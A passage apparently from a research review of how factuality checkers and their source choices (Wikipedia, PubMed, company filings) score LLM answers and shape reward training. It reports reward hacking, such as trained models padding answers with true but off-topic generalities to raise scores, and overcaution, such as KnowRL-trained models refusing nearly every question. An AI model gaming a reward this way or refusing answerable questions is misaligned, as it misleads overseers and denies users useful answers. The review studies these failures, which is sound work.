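Even famous people have much shorter articles in other languages than in English. For each language, Shafayat and colleagues picked the 100 people with the longest articles among 10,000 drawn at random, keeping only those who also had an English article. The Swahili articles averaged 866 words in translation, compared with 5,003 for the English articles on the same people. The Spanish articles averaged 3,354 words, compared with 6,896 in English.

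Shen and colleagues provide more recent figures, based on November 2025 copies of 316 language editions of Wikipedia. They took facts from Wikidata and searched for each one in the text, tables and information boxes of the subject's own Wikipedia page. Because the facts came from a database and not from a model, differences in model accuracy can't affect the result.

| Size of the language edition | Languages | Facts matched on the subject's page |
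| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 100,000 articles | 71 | 79% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 articles | 94 | 58% |
| Fewer than 10,000 articles | 151 | 36% |

These are shares of facts whose subject has an entry in the edition. People and places without one would lower them further.

Part of the gap comes from the matching software. Shen and colleagues estimate that it missed 17% of facts in the largest editions and 36% in the smallest. If these are shares of the facts that the pages actually contain, the true figures would be about 95% and 56%. In small editions, the software often missed facts because Wikidata lacked the local spelling of a name. A fact-checker that searches for names could fail in the same way.

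A developer also cannot count on other languages to fill every gap. Shen and colleagues matched 68% of distinct facts in at least one edition, but only 32% in two or more.

### Separating the source from the model

Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, varied the source and the language separately. They chose 485 well-known people with Wikipedia pages in all of 19 languages and had six open models write their biographies in each language. They scored each biography twice, first against the opening summary of the Wikipedia article in the same language, and then, after translating the biography into English, against the English summary.

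| Language group | Checked against own-language Wikipedia | Checked against English Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Japanese, Chinese, Spanish, French, Polish | 58.5% | 69.3% |
| Eight languages with less text online, such as Korean and Hindi | 47.8% | 61.3% |
| Bengali, Malay, Tamil, Swahili, Javanese | 44.4% | 47.6% |

Each row covers the same biographies, so differences across it show the effect of the source. In the two middle groups, switching from English to own-language Wikipedia lowered the score by 11 to 14 points. The right-hand column shows the effect of language, because every group in it is checked against the same English summaries. The score in that column fell by 24 points from English to the last group.

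For these people, the models' own weakness in some languages seems to matter more than the choice of Wikipedia edition. In the left-hand column, some of the apparent effect of the source could also come from the checking model, which had to work in each language and may have made more mistakes in some of them. All 485 people are famous enough to have pages in 19 languages, and the source could matter much more for someone known in only one country.

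*An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* (2024) found that checking claims against the internet instead of Wikipedia improved the accuracy of scores most in languages with medium or low amounts of text available. It attributes this to the quality and coverage of Wikipedia pages in those languages. Extracting claims also worked less well in these languages, so an answer can lose points before its claims are checked.

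### Region and gender

Evidence on whether factuality scores differ by region depends on how famous the subjects are. Shafayat and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of the people who led each country in 2015 and checked them against English Wikipedia. In the English biographies, Wikipedia supported an average of 61% of the claims about leaders in Africa, Asia and Europe and 63% of those about leaders in the Americas. Presidents and prime ministers have detailed English articles wherever they govern, so this test can't show whether answers about lesser-known subjects, such as a mayor or a village, are marked down.

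Some regions are documented much more than others. Among the subjects with a known location in *FactNet*, 34% are in Europe and 18% in North America, but only 5% are in sub-Saharan Africa. The imbalance grew slightly when Shen and colleagues counted only links and information boxes, their most reliable kinds of match. Europe's share rose to 35.4% and sub-Saharan Africa's fell from 5.0% to 4.4%. A developer who accepts only these matches would therefore lose a larger share of the facts about sub-Saharan Africa than of those about Europe.

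In *FactNet*, women also make up a smaller share of people under the stricter evidence standard, at 20.3% compared with 22.1% of people with any matched evidence. These shares imply that a woman with matched evidence is about 10% less likely than a man to have evidence that meets the standard. In the smallest language editions, women make up 18.8% of people with any matched evidence.

*Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) found little bias in the ethnic origins of the names that three models invented when asked who had written academic papers. It used software to guess each surname's origin. Chinese names made up 17.3% of the invented names and 16.2% of the names in the real papers, and the paper calls the overall bias "practically modest". It did not test how often a source confirms what models get right.

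That second question is still open for gender. The shares in *FactNet* show that Wikipedia has fewer articles about women than about men, but not whether a true claim about a woman who has an article is less likely to be supported there than one about a man. To find out, researchers could collect true claims about women and men of similar prominence and run the same search on both.

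## What happens in medicine, science and finance?

Claims about obscure people often go unconfirmed because few sources cover them. Medicine has many sources, with 33.4 million records in the 2022 edition of the research database PubMed, but a true medical claim can still go unconfirmed if none of them covers the same dose and the same kind of patient. Similarly, a company's full-year figure can't confirm a claim about one quarter.

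### Why well-documented subjects leave claims unconfirmed

Medical advice usually comes with conditions, which can be lost when an answer is split into separate claims. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer telling a patient that if their tests are uncommon, the doctors may recommend a specialist who knows those tests. FActScore's splitting method turned this into several claims, including that the tests are uncommon and that the doctors may recommend a specialist. The answer didn't say that the tests were uncommon, and the claim about the specialist leaves out the condition.

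Some questions have no settled answer. HealthFC is a set of 750 claims about everyday health that medical experts checked against clinical trials and reviews. *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification* uses only 327 of them, because the experts had found no conclusive evidence about the other 56%. Researchers also overturn earlier findings. Ai and colleagues' test set includes a claim that the nucleus niobium-86 has a long-lived excited state with a half-life of about 56 seconds. Physicists reported this state and later showed that it doesn't exist. The literature contains both the report and the correction, and a search may return only one.

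PubMed provides titles and abstracts, but many details appear only in a paper's full text, which may be behind a paywall. *Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to check claims against abstracts, then ran it on about 57,000 statements from clinical guidelines, each with a single citation. The model rated 54% of the statements as at least partly supported by the cited article's abstract and 5% as contradicted by it. That leaves about 41% unconfirmed, even though experts wrote the statements and chose the citations. Some of these citations are probably poor, and the model makes mistakes. Two annotators reviewed 100 of the apparent contradictions and upheld only 32. One reason they recorded for the others was that the model lacked information because it had seen only the title and abstract.

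Access to the full text helped in one test, but short extracted facts helped more. Ai and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge 200 scientific claims using the same retrieved papers in different forms. Its verdicts matched the expert databases 65% of the time with abstracts, 70% with full text where available, and 77% with short facts that another model had extracted from the papers. Part of the difficulty is therefore finding the relevant sentence in a long document.

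### Doctors' answers against a medical library

Huang and colleagues measured how much of a doctor's advice can be confirmed using a collection of medical references. They took 300 questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply to the public, and instructed a Llama model to add explanations and sympathetic remarks to each reply without changing the recommendations. They then split each expanded answer into about 14 claims and checked every claim against two sources, the doctor's original reply and a collection of PubMed abstracts, medical textbooks and the clinical reference work StatPearls. The software retrieved five passages from the collection for each claim.

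On average, the doctor's reply supported 93% of an answer's claims and the medical collection supported 63%. At least 30% of the claims in an average answer were therefore supported by the doctor's reply but not by the collection. Huang and colleagues found that the checker rejected true claims mainly because the search returned no relevant passages.

Doctors can be wrong, and a doctor's reply can also support uncheckable statements such as "I spoke with your doctor". Such statements probably don't explain most of the gap, because it was almost as wide (94% against 65%) when the team extracted claims with VeriScore, and a small hand check found no uncheckable statements among VeriScore's claims. But VeriScore is so strict that it found no claims in 44 of the 300 answers, which would leave those answers without a score.

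The collection originally included Wikipedia, but Huang and colleagues removed it because searches sometimes returned the plots of medical films and television shows.

### PubMed, Wikipedia and Google on four sets of health claims

In *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, Vladika and Matthes compared sources while keeping the rest of the checker fixed. They used four sets of claims:

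- SciFact has 693 claims that experts wrote from sentences in research papers.
- PubMedQA has 890 claims derived from PubMed abstracts.
- HealthFC has the 327 everyday health claims with a clear answer.
- CoVert has 264 claims from Twitter about what causes what, such as vaccines causing autism.

For each claim, the software retrieved ten documents from 20.6 million PubMed abstracts or 6.6 million Wikipedia articles and kept the ten most relevant sentences. It searched with either BM25, which matches shared words, or semantic search, which matches meaning. When it used Google instead, it took the snippets of the top ten results. A small language model, DeBERTa-v3, then judged whether this evidence supported or refuted the claim.

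The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of true claims that the checker accepts with the share of accepted claims that are true.

| Evidence | SciFact | PubMedQA | HealthFC | CoVert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text supplied with each set | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.9 | 83.4 |
| PubMed, BM25 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 69.7 | 79.5 |
| PubMed, semantic search | 76.8 | 74.5 | 72.0 | 76.2 |
| Wikipedia, BM25 | 74.8 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 75.2 |
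| Wikipedia, semantic search | 75.4 | 73.2 | 76.5 | 82.5 |
| Google snippets | 82.7 | 78.5 | 74.5 | 72.3 |
| Accepting every claim | 79.4 | 76.6 | 76.4 | 85.7 |

PubMed beat Wikipedia by about one point on the two research sets and lost by three to five points on the two everyday sets, when each source was used with its better search method. Vladika and Matthes conclude that PubMed suits specialized claims and Wikipedia suits popular ones.

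The last row, which isn't from their paper, shows the F1 of a checker that accepts every claim. That F1 is high because 62% to 75% of the claims in each set are true. Few of the other scores beat it, so F1 is a poor guide here. The published figures imply that on SciFact with BM25, the checker rejected about 65% of the false claims when it used PubMed and 24% when it used Wikipedia, a much larger advantage for PubMed than the F1 scores suggest. They also imply that on HealthFC it accepted at least three quarters of the false claims whatever the source.

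PubMed also had an advantage on SciFact and PubMedQA, because their claims come from research it indexes. Vladika and Matthes similarly attribute Google's high scores on these datasets to its ability to find the exact sentence behind a claim.

In one of Vladika and Matthes's examples, the verdict depended on which sentence the search picked. The claim was that taking vitamin C regularly prevents colds. When the software searched Wikipedia, it retrieved a statement that a Cochrane review had found no preventive effect, and correctly rejected the claim. When it searched PubMed, it retrieved a sentence suggesting that people with colds might try vitamin C, and wrongly accepted the claim. Vladika and Matthes explain such cases by noting that Wikipedia often cites reviews, while a PubMed search may find a single study that disagrees with the consensus. But their reference list shows that the PubMed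 sentence also came from a Cochrane review. The sentence was about treating colds rather than preventing them.

The scores are outdated because checkers no longer use models like DeBERTa. The test also can't measure how many claims each source leaves unconfirmed, because Vladika and Matthes removed every claim labeled "not enough information" and didn't let the checker give that verdict.

Newer models still make mistakes when checking a claim against an article. Jin and colleagues gave large models, including GPT-5, the article to check against and found average accuracies of only 72% to 74% on five biomedical test sets. Flaws in the tests account for part of the shortfall. When annotators reviewed 200 of Med-V1's apparent mistakes on the same sets, they judged that in 139 of them either the verdict was defensible or the claim was badly formed.

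### A precise answer against a general one

Vladika and Matthes's search results for semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and weight loss, can show how the choice of source determines which of two accurate answers is judged correct. The Wikipedia passage lists possible side effects, including nausea, headache and fatigue. The PubMed passage reports that digestive side effects were more common with 2.4 mg once a week than with a placebo, but were typically mild to moderate and temporary. The two answers below are only illustrations, and their verdicts are based on those two passages alone.

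| Claim | Wikipedia passage | PubMed passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General answer: it can cause nausea | supported | unconfirmed |
| General answer: it can cause headaches | supported | unconfirmed |
| General answer: it can cause fatigue | supported | unconfirmed |
| Precise answer: it can cause nausea | supported | unconfirmed |
| Precise answer: at 2.4 mg a week, digestive side effects are more common than with a placebo | unconfirmed | supported |
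| Precise answer: these effects are usually mild to moderate | unconfirmed | supported |
| Precise answer: they usually pass | unconfirmed | supported |

The Wikipedia passage supports all three claims in the general answer but only one of the four in the precise answer, so the model learns to prefer the general answer. The PubMed passage supports none of the general answer's claims and three of the precise answer's, which reverses the preference. Neither passage contradicts any claim, so the answers tie on the contradiction-only score and FactTune's procedure would drop the pair.

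The same two failures occur in practice, although a real search would narrow these gaps by returning more than one passage. Huang and colleagues found that their checker tended to accept overly general claims, because such claims are relevant to many documents. Vladika and Matthes tested the true claim that semaglutide's most common side effects are digestive. Wikipedia's list didn't rank the effects, so the checker, which had no third verdict, marked the claim as refuted.

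### Does the matching source always win?

An earlier comparison, *The Choice of Knowledge Base in Automated Claim Checking* (Stammbach, Zhang and Ash, 2022), covers more than medicine. It ran one checker on six sets of claims with four sources: the opening sections of 5.5 million Wikipedia articles, 77 million scientific abstracts, two million *New York Times* articles and Google snippets. The checker used RoBERTa, an older type of model, trained to check claims against Wikipedia. It could label a claim supported, refuted or "not enough info".

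The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts. Without evidence, the checker almost always answered "not enough info", so the last column is roughly the score it would get by always giving that answer.

| Claims | Wikipedia | Science abstracts | *New York Times* | Google | All four | No evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEVER (written from Wikipedia) | 74 | 47 | 55 | 72 | 75 | 38 |
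| SciFact (research papers) | 39 | 60 | 39 | 50 | 59 | 38 |
| Climate change | 43 | 45 | 43 | 36 | 47 | 34 |
| US presidential debates | 1 | 1 | 10 | 26 | 21 | 0 |
| Search engine queries | 38 | 31 | 36 | 61 | 54 | 14 |
| Fool Me Twice (written from Wikipedia) | 24 | 9 | 16 | 40 | 41 | 0 |

The matching source was clearly the best single source only on SciFact. Wikipedia was best on FEVER and scientific abstracts were best on climate change, each by just two points. Google was best on the other three datasets, even Fool Me Twice, which comes from a game in which players write hard-to-check claims from Wikipedia articles. One possible reason Google did better than Wikipedia there is that the Wikipedia copy contained only the articles' opening sections.

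A large specialist collection can also be a poor source for checking ordinary facts. With 77 million scientific abstracts, the checker scored 47% on FEVER's general-knowledge claims, only nine points better than with no evidence. Abstracts rarely include facts such as who directed a film. Medical answers also contain ordinary background, such as who makes a drug, and a developer who checked them only against research abstracts would penalize those claims.

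Most of the checker's errors were "not enough info" verdicts on claims it should have marked as supported or refuted. It rarely confused supported claims with refuted ones. A source that doesn't match the claims therefore mainly increases u.

Combining all four sources didn't reliably help. The combination scored seven points below Google alone on search engine queries and one point below the scientific abstracts alone on SciFact. In one case, the checker found the right evidence about infections after a stem cell transplant when it used only the scientific abstracts, but less relevant text from Google displaced that evidence when it could use every source. Stammbach and colleagues had more success choosing the source whose evidence received the highest average confidence score from the checker for each set. This method matched the best single source on five of the six sets.

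Better models would raise all these numbers, but no model can find evidence in a source that doesn't contain it.

### Missing evidence and unresolved evidence

ProClaim, a system by Ai and colleagues for checking scientific claims, separates unconfirmed claims with no relevant evidence from those with inconclusive evidence. If a thorough search finds nothing to back a claim, ProClaim labels it "refute", the same label it gives a contradicted claim. It labels a claim "uncertain" if the relevant evidence is ambiguous, incomplete or conflicting.

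They justify this by analogy with statistical tests, where a hypothesis isn't accepted until there is evidence for it. "Refute" therefore means that the evidence doesn't warrant accepting the claim, which may still be true. The convention suits expert databases, which should list a protein interaction only if someone has demonstrated it. It is also reasonable if the search is thorough enough for coverage to be close to 1.

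But systems vary widely in thoroughness, so the number of unresolved claims evidently depends on the checker as much as on the science. Ai and colleagues gave several systems the same 85 nuclear physics claims and verdict definitions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, using a single search, labeled 2% of the claims "uncertain", while OpenScholar, a system for reviewing scientific literature, gave no clear verdict on 98%.

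Other biomedical checkers draw the lines elsewhere:

- *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* (2026) lets a model search PubMed up to five times but allows only "supported" or "refuted", so a claim that nobody has studied has no suitable verdict.
- *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) uses "unaddressed" both for claims with no evidence and for those with insufficient evidence.
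- *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) uses "unverifiable" if the evidence is silent or only loosely related, and "refuted" if it contradicts any part of a claim.
- *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which compares clinical claims with quotations from guidelines, tells the checking model to choose the less favorable verdict when it can't decide between two.

A developer who switches from one of these checkers to another may therefore change many labels without changing the source.

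### Investment memos

Financial claims have an unusually well-defined source, because a company's official filings are the authority on its own results. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents write 1,440 memos covering 30 companies and 12 quarters. For each memo, the agent was to use only a supplied bundle of official documents, such as the quarterly report and the earnings release. Software then split the memos into 77,272 claims and checked them against the same bundles.

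Each claim received one of five verdicts. "Verified" and "partially verified" mean full and partial support. "Not applicable" covers uncheckable statements, such as an overall judgment that the outlook is constructive. "Unverified" means the available evidence can't settle a checkable claim, and Luo and colleagues don't count these claims as errors. "Refuted" requires evidence for the same company, period and accounting measure that directly contradicts the claim.

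The documents contradicted only 1.2% to 1.8% of each agent's claims. But a memo contains around 50 claims, so 37% to 41% of the memos had at least one contradicted claim. The next table leaves out uncheckable statements and counts partially verified claims as supported.

| Agent | Supported | Unconfirmed | Contradicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 91.4% | 6.4% | 2.2% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 87.1% | 11.5% | 1.4% |
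| DeepSeek (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 89.9% | 8.8% | 1.3% |
| Qwen (qwen3.8-flash) | 91.2% | 7.5% | 1.3% |

Codex has the largest shares of both supported and contradicted claims, so it ranks first if unconfirmed claims count as false and last under the contradiction-only score. It falls behind Qwen if each unconfirmed claim gets more than about 0.2 points. About a third of Codex's contradicted claims were statements that the company had not disclosed a figure that was in the documents.

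One unconfirmed financial claim comes from a memo about Home Depot, which put the average customer purchase at $89.11, up from $88.87 a year earlier. The checker found no matching figure and marked the claim as unverified. The agent could have invented both numbers, but it had the company's documents, so the checker may have missed a table. The checker was also inconsistent about another figure. It marked sales of $556.90 per square foot as refuted in the memo's text, but marked the table row containing the same figure and its yearly change as partially verified. A broader source may not help much with such figures, because any website that prints them is probably copying the company.

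An investment professional who read some of the memos found claims about events after the period that the documents covered. Such claims can be labeled unverified because nothing in the documents contradicts them. The unverified category therefore mixes correctly copied figures that the checker missed with information that the agent was not supposed to use.

Luo and colleagues reviewed 200 refuted claims by hand and agreed with 94% of the verdicts. Their audit of the verified claims still has placeholders instead of results, so the error rate for those verdicts is unknown.

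### Training on labels from specialist sources

FactTune's preference pairs for medical questions were based on Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues based theirs on the hospital records of individual patients. Training on these pairs reduced the share of contradicted claims in summaries of hospital stays from 10.7% to 1.9%, as measured by the checker used in building the pairs. As measured by GPT-4o, which was not used to build them, the share fell from 11.6% to 6.4%. The smaller drop is probably the better estimate, since a model can learn to write text that passes the particular checker used to label its training data. Two researchers also compared 100 pairs of summaries without knowing which model had written each one. They judged the trained model more faithful to the facts in 56 cases and the original model in 18.

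A patient's record covers much less than a medical library. It can show whether a patient had heart surgery, but not whether the surgery usually works. It can also leave precise claims about the patient unconfirmed. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a summary states that a patient's creatinine, a measure of kidney function, improved after treatment with fluids. The record mentions the fluids and several creatinine values but doesn't establish the improvement.

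Other projects use medical libraries to calculate rewards for reinforcement learning rather than to build preference pairs. *G-CARL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to explain medical reports to patients and checked its claims against about 20,000 drug entries, 18,200 textbook passages and 16,000 guideline passages. If the search finds no explicit evidence, a claim still counts as supported when it reflects established medical consensus and doesn't conflict with medical knowledge. This keeps ordinary background claims from being marked unsupported just because the library omits them.

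In those cases, however, the checking model has to rely on memory for the consensus, and models differ widely in which claims they accept. When Huang and colleagues had two models judge the claims in the doctors' expanded answers this way, GPT-4o accepted 70% and OpenBioLLM, a model specialized in medicine, accepted 95%. OpenBioLLM also accepted most of the badly formed claims, so its higher acceptance rate doesn't show greater medical knowledge.

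Clinicians preferred the explanations from Xie and colleagues' model, but its training reward also depended on how well an explanation met the patient's needs, so we can't attribute the preference to the medical library alone. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues report training the same model on labels from Wikipedia for comparison. Their results show that training with a specialist source can work, but not how much of the improvement depends on the choice of source.

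## What does a model learn from these labels?

Training uses only the scores of the model's answers, and it makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored higher. Those answers may have been more accurate, but they may also have been shorter or vaguer, or contained more facts that are easy to look up. The rule for unconfirmed claims affects how much each of these qualities raises the score.

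### When does an extra claim raise the score?

Suppose an answer has n claims, s of them supported and r contradicted, and the model could add one more. Let p be the probability that the new claim is true. As before, c stands for coverage and d for the chance of contradiction if the claim is false. With a checker that makes no other mistakes, the source supports the new claim with probability pc, and the expected supported share becomes (s + pc)/(n + 1). This is higher than s/n only if

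pc > s/n

The claim must therefore have a better chance of support than the average claim already in the answer. Under the contradiction-only score, the new claim raises the expected score if

(1−p)d < r/n

so it must have a lower chance of contradiction than the average claim.

The next table applies these conditions to four claims that a model might add to a biography. The numbers are made up for illustration.

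| Possible addition | p | c | d | Chance of support | Chance of contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A well-known fact | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| A guess at a famous date | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| A detail that few sources mention | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| An invented childhood anecdote | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Suppose 60% of the biography's claims are supported and 10% are contradicted. If unconfirmed claims count as false, the well-known fact and the guess both raise the expected score. The little-known detail lowers it, even though it is much more likely to be true than the guess. Under the contradiction-only score, only the guess lowers the expected score. The other three claims raise it, including the anecdote, which is almost certainly false.

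Counting unconfirmed claims as false also raises the standard for including a claim over time. Each poorly documented detail that the model leaves out increases the supported share, so the next claim needs a higher chance of being supported to be worth including. Once the share reaches 0.7, including the guess no longer helps either. If nothing stops it, this process ends in an answer with one very safe claim. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* points out that a model can state one correct fact far more easily than 50 facts without an error, yet both answers have a perfect supported share.

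Its FactGRPO reward, s/(n+1), where s is the number of supported claims and n is the total number of claims, reduces the reward for very short answers. An answer with a single supported claim scores 1/2, while one with 18 supported claims out of 20 scores 18/21, or 0.86. The length condition on its DPO pairs also removes the advantage of short answers, but a model can still gain by replacing a little-known detail with a familiar one.

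Binary RAR creates different incentives. A single contradiction removes the reward for the whole answer, so an extra claim can never raise the chance of earning it. If contradictions occur independently, each new claim multiplies that chance by 1 − (1−p)d, which is 0.99 for the little-known detail, 0.95 for the anecdote and 0.73 for the guess. The model can therefore include obscure truths with almost no loss of expected reward, but it also loses little by inventing anecdotes and risks nothing by leaving claims out.

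### What happened when Binary RAR was tried?

Chen and colleagues trained two open reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, with Binary RAR. A larger model from the same family, Qwen3-32B, checked their answers. The model being trained writes eight answers to each prompt, and the training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. If all eight earn the same reward, the prompt has no effect. As in DPO, a number β sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to its starting point.

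They compared this with two methods that count unconfirmed claims as false. One was reinforcement learning with the share of claims that VeriScore rated as supported as the reward. The other was DPO, trained on the two answers out of eight with the widest gap in that share and less than a 10% difference in length.

The table shows the percentage of errors in long and short answers. The long answers were biographies and descriptions of people, places and things from WildHallucinations. The short ones answered questions from PopQA, which covers subjects of varying popularity, and GPQA, a graduate-level science test. AlpacaEval gives a model open-ended requests and measures how often an AI judge prefers its answers, adjusting for length.

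| Training | 8B: long | 8B: short | 8B: AlpacaEval | 4B: long | 4B: short | 4B: AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 66.2 | 68.7 | 41.7 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 68.5 | 39.6 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 46.9 | 62.2 | 38.4 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 37.7 | 41.9 | 43.0 |

Binary RAR had the lowest error rates and preserved the quality of open-ended answers, while the VeriScore reward lowered the larger model's AlpacaEval score by more than 12 points. Across ten tests of general ability, the larger model averaged 61.6 before training, 62.2 after Binary RAR and 59.6 after the VeriScore reward.

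For long answers, however, the error rate is 100% minus the supported share, which counts unconfirmed claims as false. The VeriScore reward follows the same rule, which makes Binary RAR's lead over it more impressive. But the rule also means nobody knows how many of the "errors" were false.

For the larger model, the switch to reinforcement learning accounts for 12.8 of the 15.9 points by which Binary RAR beat DPO on long answers. DPO and reinforcement learning with the VeriScore reward both use the supported share, but DPO learns from answers collected once at the start, while reinforcement learning scores new answers as the model changes. The remaining 3.1 points cover every difference between the VeriScore and Binary RAR rewards, including the rule for unconfirmed claims. For the smaller model, the switch accounts for 11.8 of 21.0 points.

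### Which claims did the model stop making?

After training with Binary RAR, the 8B model's biographies contained an average of 13.6 claims, down from 30.0. Supported claims fell from 8.8 to 8.6 per biography, and unsupported claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model filtered out uncertain statements and kept the correct ones.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion covers only claims that the source could confirm, and some of the 16 missing claims may have been true but unconfirmed. In the hand checks of other models' answers, 10% to 57% of the unsupported or undecidable claims turned out to be true. At those rates, each biography would have lost about two to nine true claims. The lower end seems more likely here, because the model probably dropped the claims it was least sure of.

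The results show no sign that the contradiction-only reward taught the model to invent details that no source mentions, although it could have. The all-or-nothing scoring probably helped. If the source contradicts only one false claim in ten, an answer with 15 false claims has a 21% chance of avoiding any contradiction, compared with 59% for an answer with five. The model also can't predict which of its inventions the source could refute. Leaving out low-confidence claims is a simpler way to earn the reward, and what the model learns on well-documented prompts can carry over to less documented ones.

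### Where does "I don't know" come from?

For the short questions, the instructions told the models to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The untrained 8B model seldom did. After Binary RAR, it declined 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. The published rates imply the following breakdown:

| | PopQA before | PopQA after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
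| Correct | 20% | 18% | 49% | 44% |
| Wrong | 71% | 27% | 50% | 28% |
| Declined | 8% | 55% | 1% | 28% |

Almost all the new refusals on PopQA replaced wrong answers. On GPQA, the model gave up about one correct answer for every five wrong ones it avoided. When it had to guess, it did slightly better than before on both tests, so it hadn't lost the knowledge.

Binary RAR gives "I don't know" the same reward as a correct answer, so a guess can never earn more than a refusal. Only the penalty for moving away from the original model discourages the trained model from declining every question. When Chen and colleagues set the weight of this penalty, β, to 0.001 in one test, the model wrote answers too short to be informative, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this.

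Other methods directly set the reward for declining to answer. For KnowRL, Ren and colleagues gave the model 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. Amatya and colleagues calculate that an attempt with probability p of being correct earns 3p − 1 points on average, so it earns more than declining only if p is above 2/3. When Ren and colleagues changed the reward for declining to −1, the model gave significantly more wrong answers.

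Rewarding a model for declining to answer can also lead it to refuse almost every question. In four of Amatya and colleagues' attempts to reproduce KnowRL, the model refused 97% to 100% of questions by the end of training. In another, which used the published learning rate and began with supervised training, it refused only 0.2%. They also tested the released KnowRL model on 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It refused 93% of them, up from 10% for the model it was trained from, and answered two correctly, down from nine. Its official score still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because that score counts only the questions a model answers.

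How often a model refuses therefore depends largely on the reward the developer sets for refusals, which is a separate choice from the rule for unconfirmed claims. Training with the VeriScore reward seems to have made Qwen3-8B decline more often, even though an "I don't know" contains no supported claims to count. The trained model got 43.6% of PopQA questions wrong. If it got about 20% right, as it did when it had to guess, it declined more than a third.

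### True statements about something else

A model that knows little about a topic can also answer with facts about a related one. In early experiments for *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a model asked about Leon Wildes said that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Amatya and colleagues found similar answers when they trained a model with the FactGRPO reward. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named some famous ones. The answer received a factuality reward of 0.93. Since the reward is s/(n+1), a score that high requires at least 13 claims, nearly all of them supported. A bare admission of ignorance would have scored 0. The model answered a question about a humorist called Shaolin with an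 account of the Shaolin Temple (0.84), and one about Rangi Te Kanawa with a biography of the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa (0.67).

These generalities are true and well documented, so they would score well under any of the scoring rules. Counting unconfirmed claims as false gives them a further advantage over real knowledge of the subject. A biography of Suarez with 13 true claims and coverage of 0.5 would average 0.46, half as much as the generalities. Under a contradiction-only score, both answers would get full marks.

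The examples come from a training run that left out FactGRPO's relevance term, which adds a bonus if an AI judge picks the answer over one from the original model. Amatya and colleagues repeated the training with the term included and found no measurable benefit. The bonus is at most 0.1, so the reward for a long list of generalities can easily exceed it.

The reward clearly favors filler, but it is less clear that training made the problem worse. In biographies, 1.4 of 12.0 supported claims were irrelevant to the prompt before FactGRPO training, and 1.1 of 10.1 were irrelevant after it. In answers to other factual requests, the figures were 4.0 of 19.9 before and 4.4 of 17.6 after. These counts are probably too high, since human annotators upheld only 55% of the automatic "irrelevant" labels. The training was also brief, at about a tenth of the published number of steps, and the model had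 hardly begun to exploit the reward.

### Which effects come from the rule?

Binary RAR and the VeriScore reward differ in other ways besides how they treat unconfirmed claims. Binary RAR scores the whole answer instead of separate claims, and the score is always 0 or 1. Its checker is given eight passages of up to 512 tokens for the whole answer, while VeriScore's is given four passages of up to 256 tokens for each claim. Training with Binary RAR ran for about 2,000 steps, but Chen and colleagues stopped training with the VeriScore reward at 1,000 because the model's general abilities were getting worse.

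They tested three rewards that fall between the two:

| Reward | What is judged | Unconfirmed claims | Possible values | Reported effect on answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VeriScore | each claim | count as false | any share from 0 to 1 | general statements, true but irrelevant facts |
| Binary VeriScore | each claim | count as false | 1 if the share passes 0.5, otherwise 0 | lower quality |
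| Conflict-only VeriScore | each claim | no penalty | any share from 0 to 1 | true but less relevant facts, lower AlpacaEval score |
| Rating-based RAR | whole answer | no penalty | 0 to 10 | a style that the checker favors |
| Binary RAR | whole answer | no penalty | 0 or 1 | quality preserved |

Conflict-only VeriScore comes closest to isolating the rule. It keeps VeriScore's separate claims and continuous scale, but rewards the share of claims that the source doesn't contradict. One argument for it is that if a search returns only irrelevant documents, all the answers get the same score, so a failed search can't favor one over another. The model learned to add true statements that were less relevant to the prompt, and its AlpacaEval score fell. You would expect this padding, because each extra uncontradicted claim lowers the share that is contradicted.

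Leniency toward unconfirmed claims was therefore not enough to preserve quality. Chen and colleagues credit the combination of judging the whole answer and giving a binary reward for preserving it. They graph the results of these tests without stating the numbers, so it is hard to tell how much the rule alone changed the error rate.

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a binary reward for the whole answer that counted unconfirmed claims as false. An answer earned 1 only if an AI judge found no unsupported or contradicted sentences in it. The judge relied on the document in the prompt if there was one, and otherwise on general knowledge.

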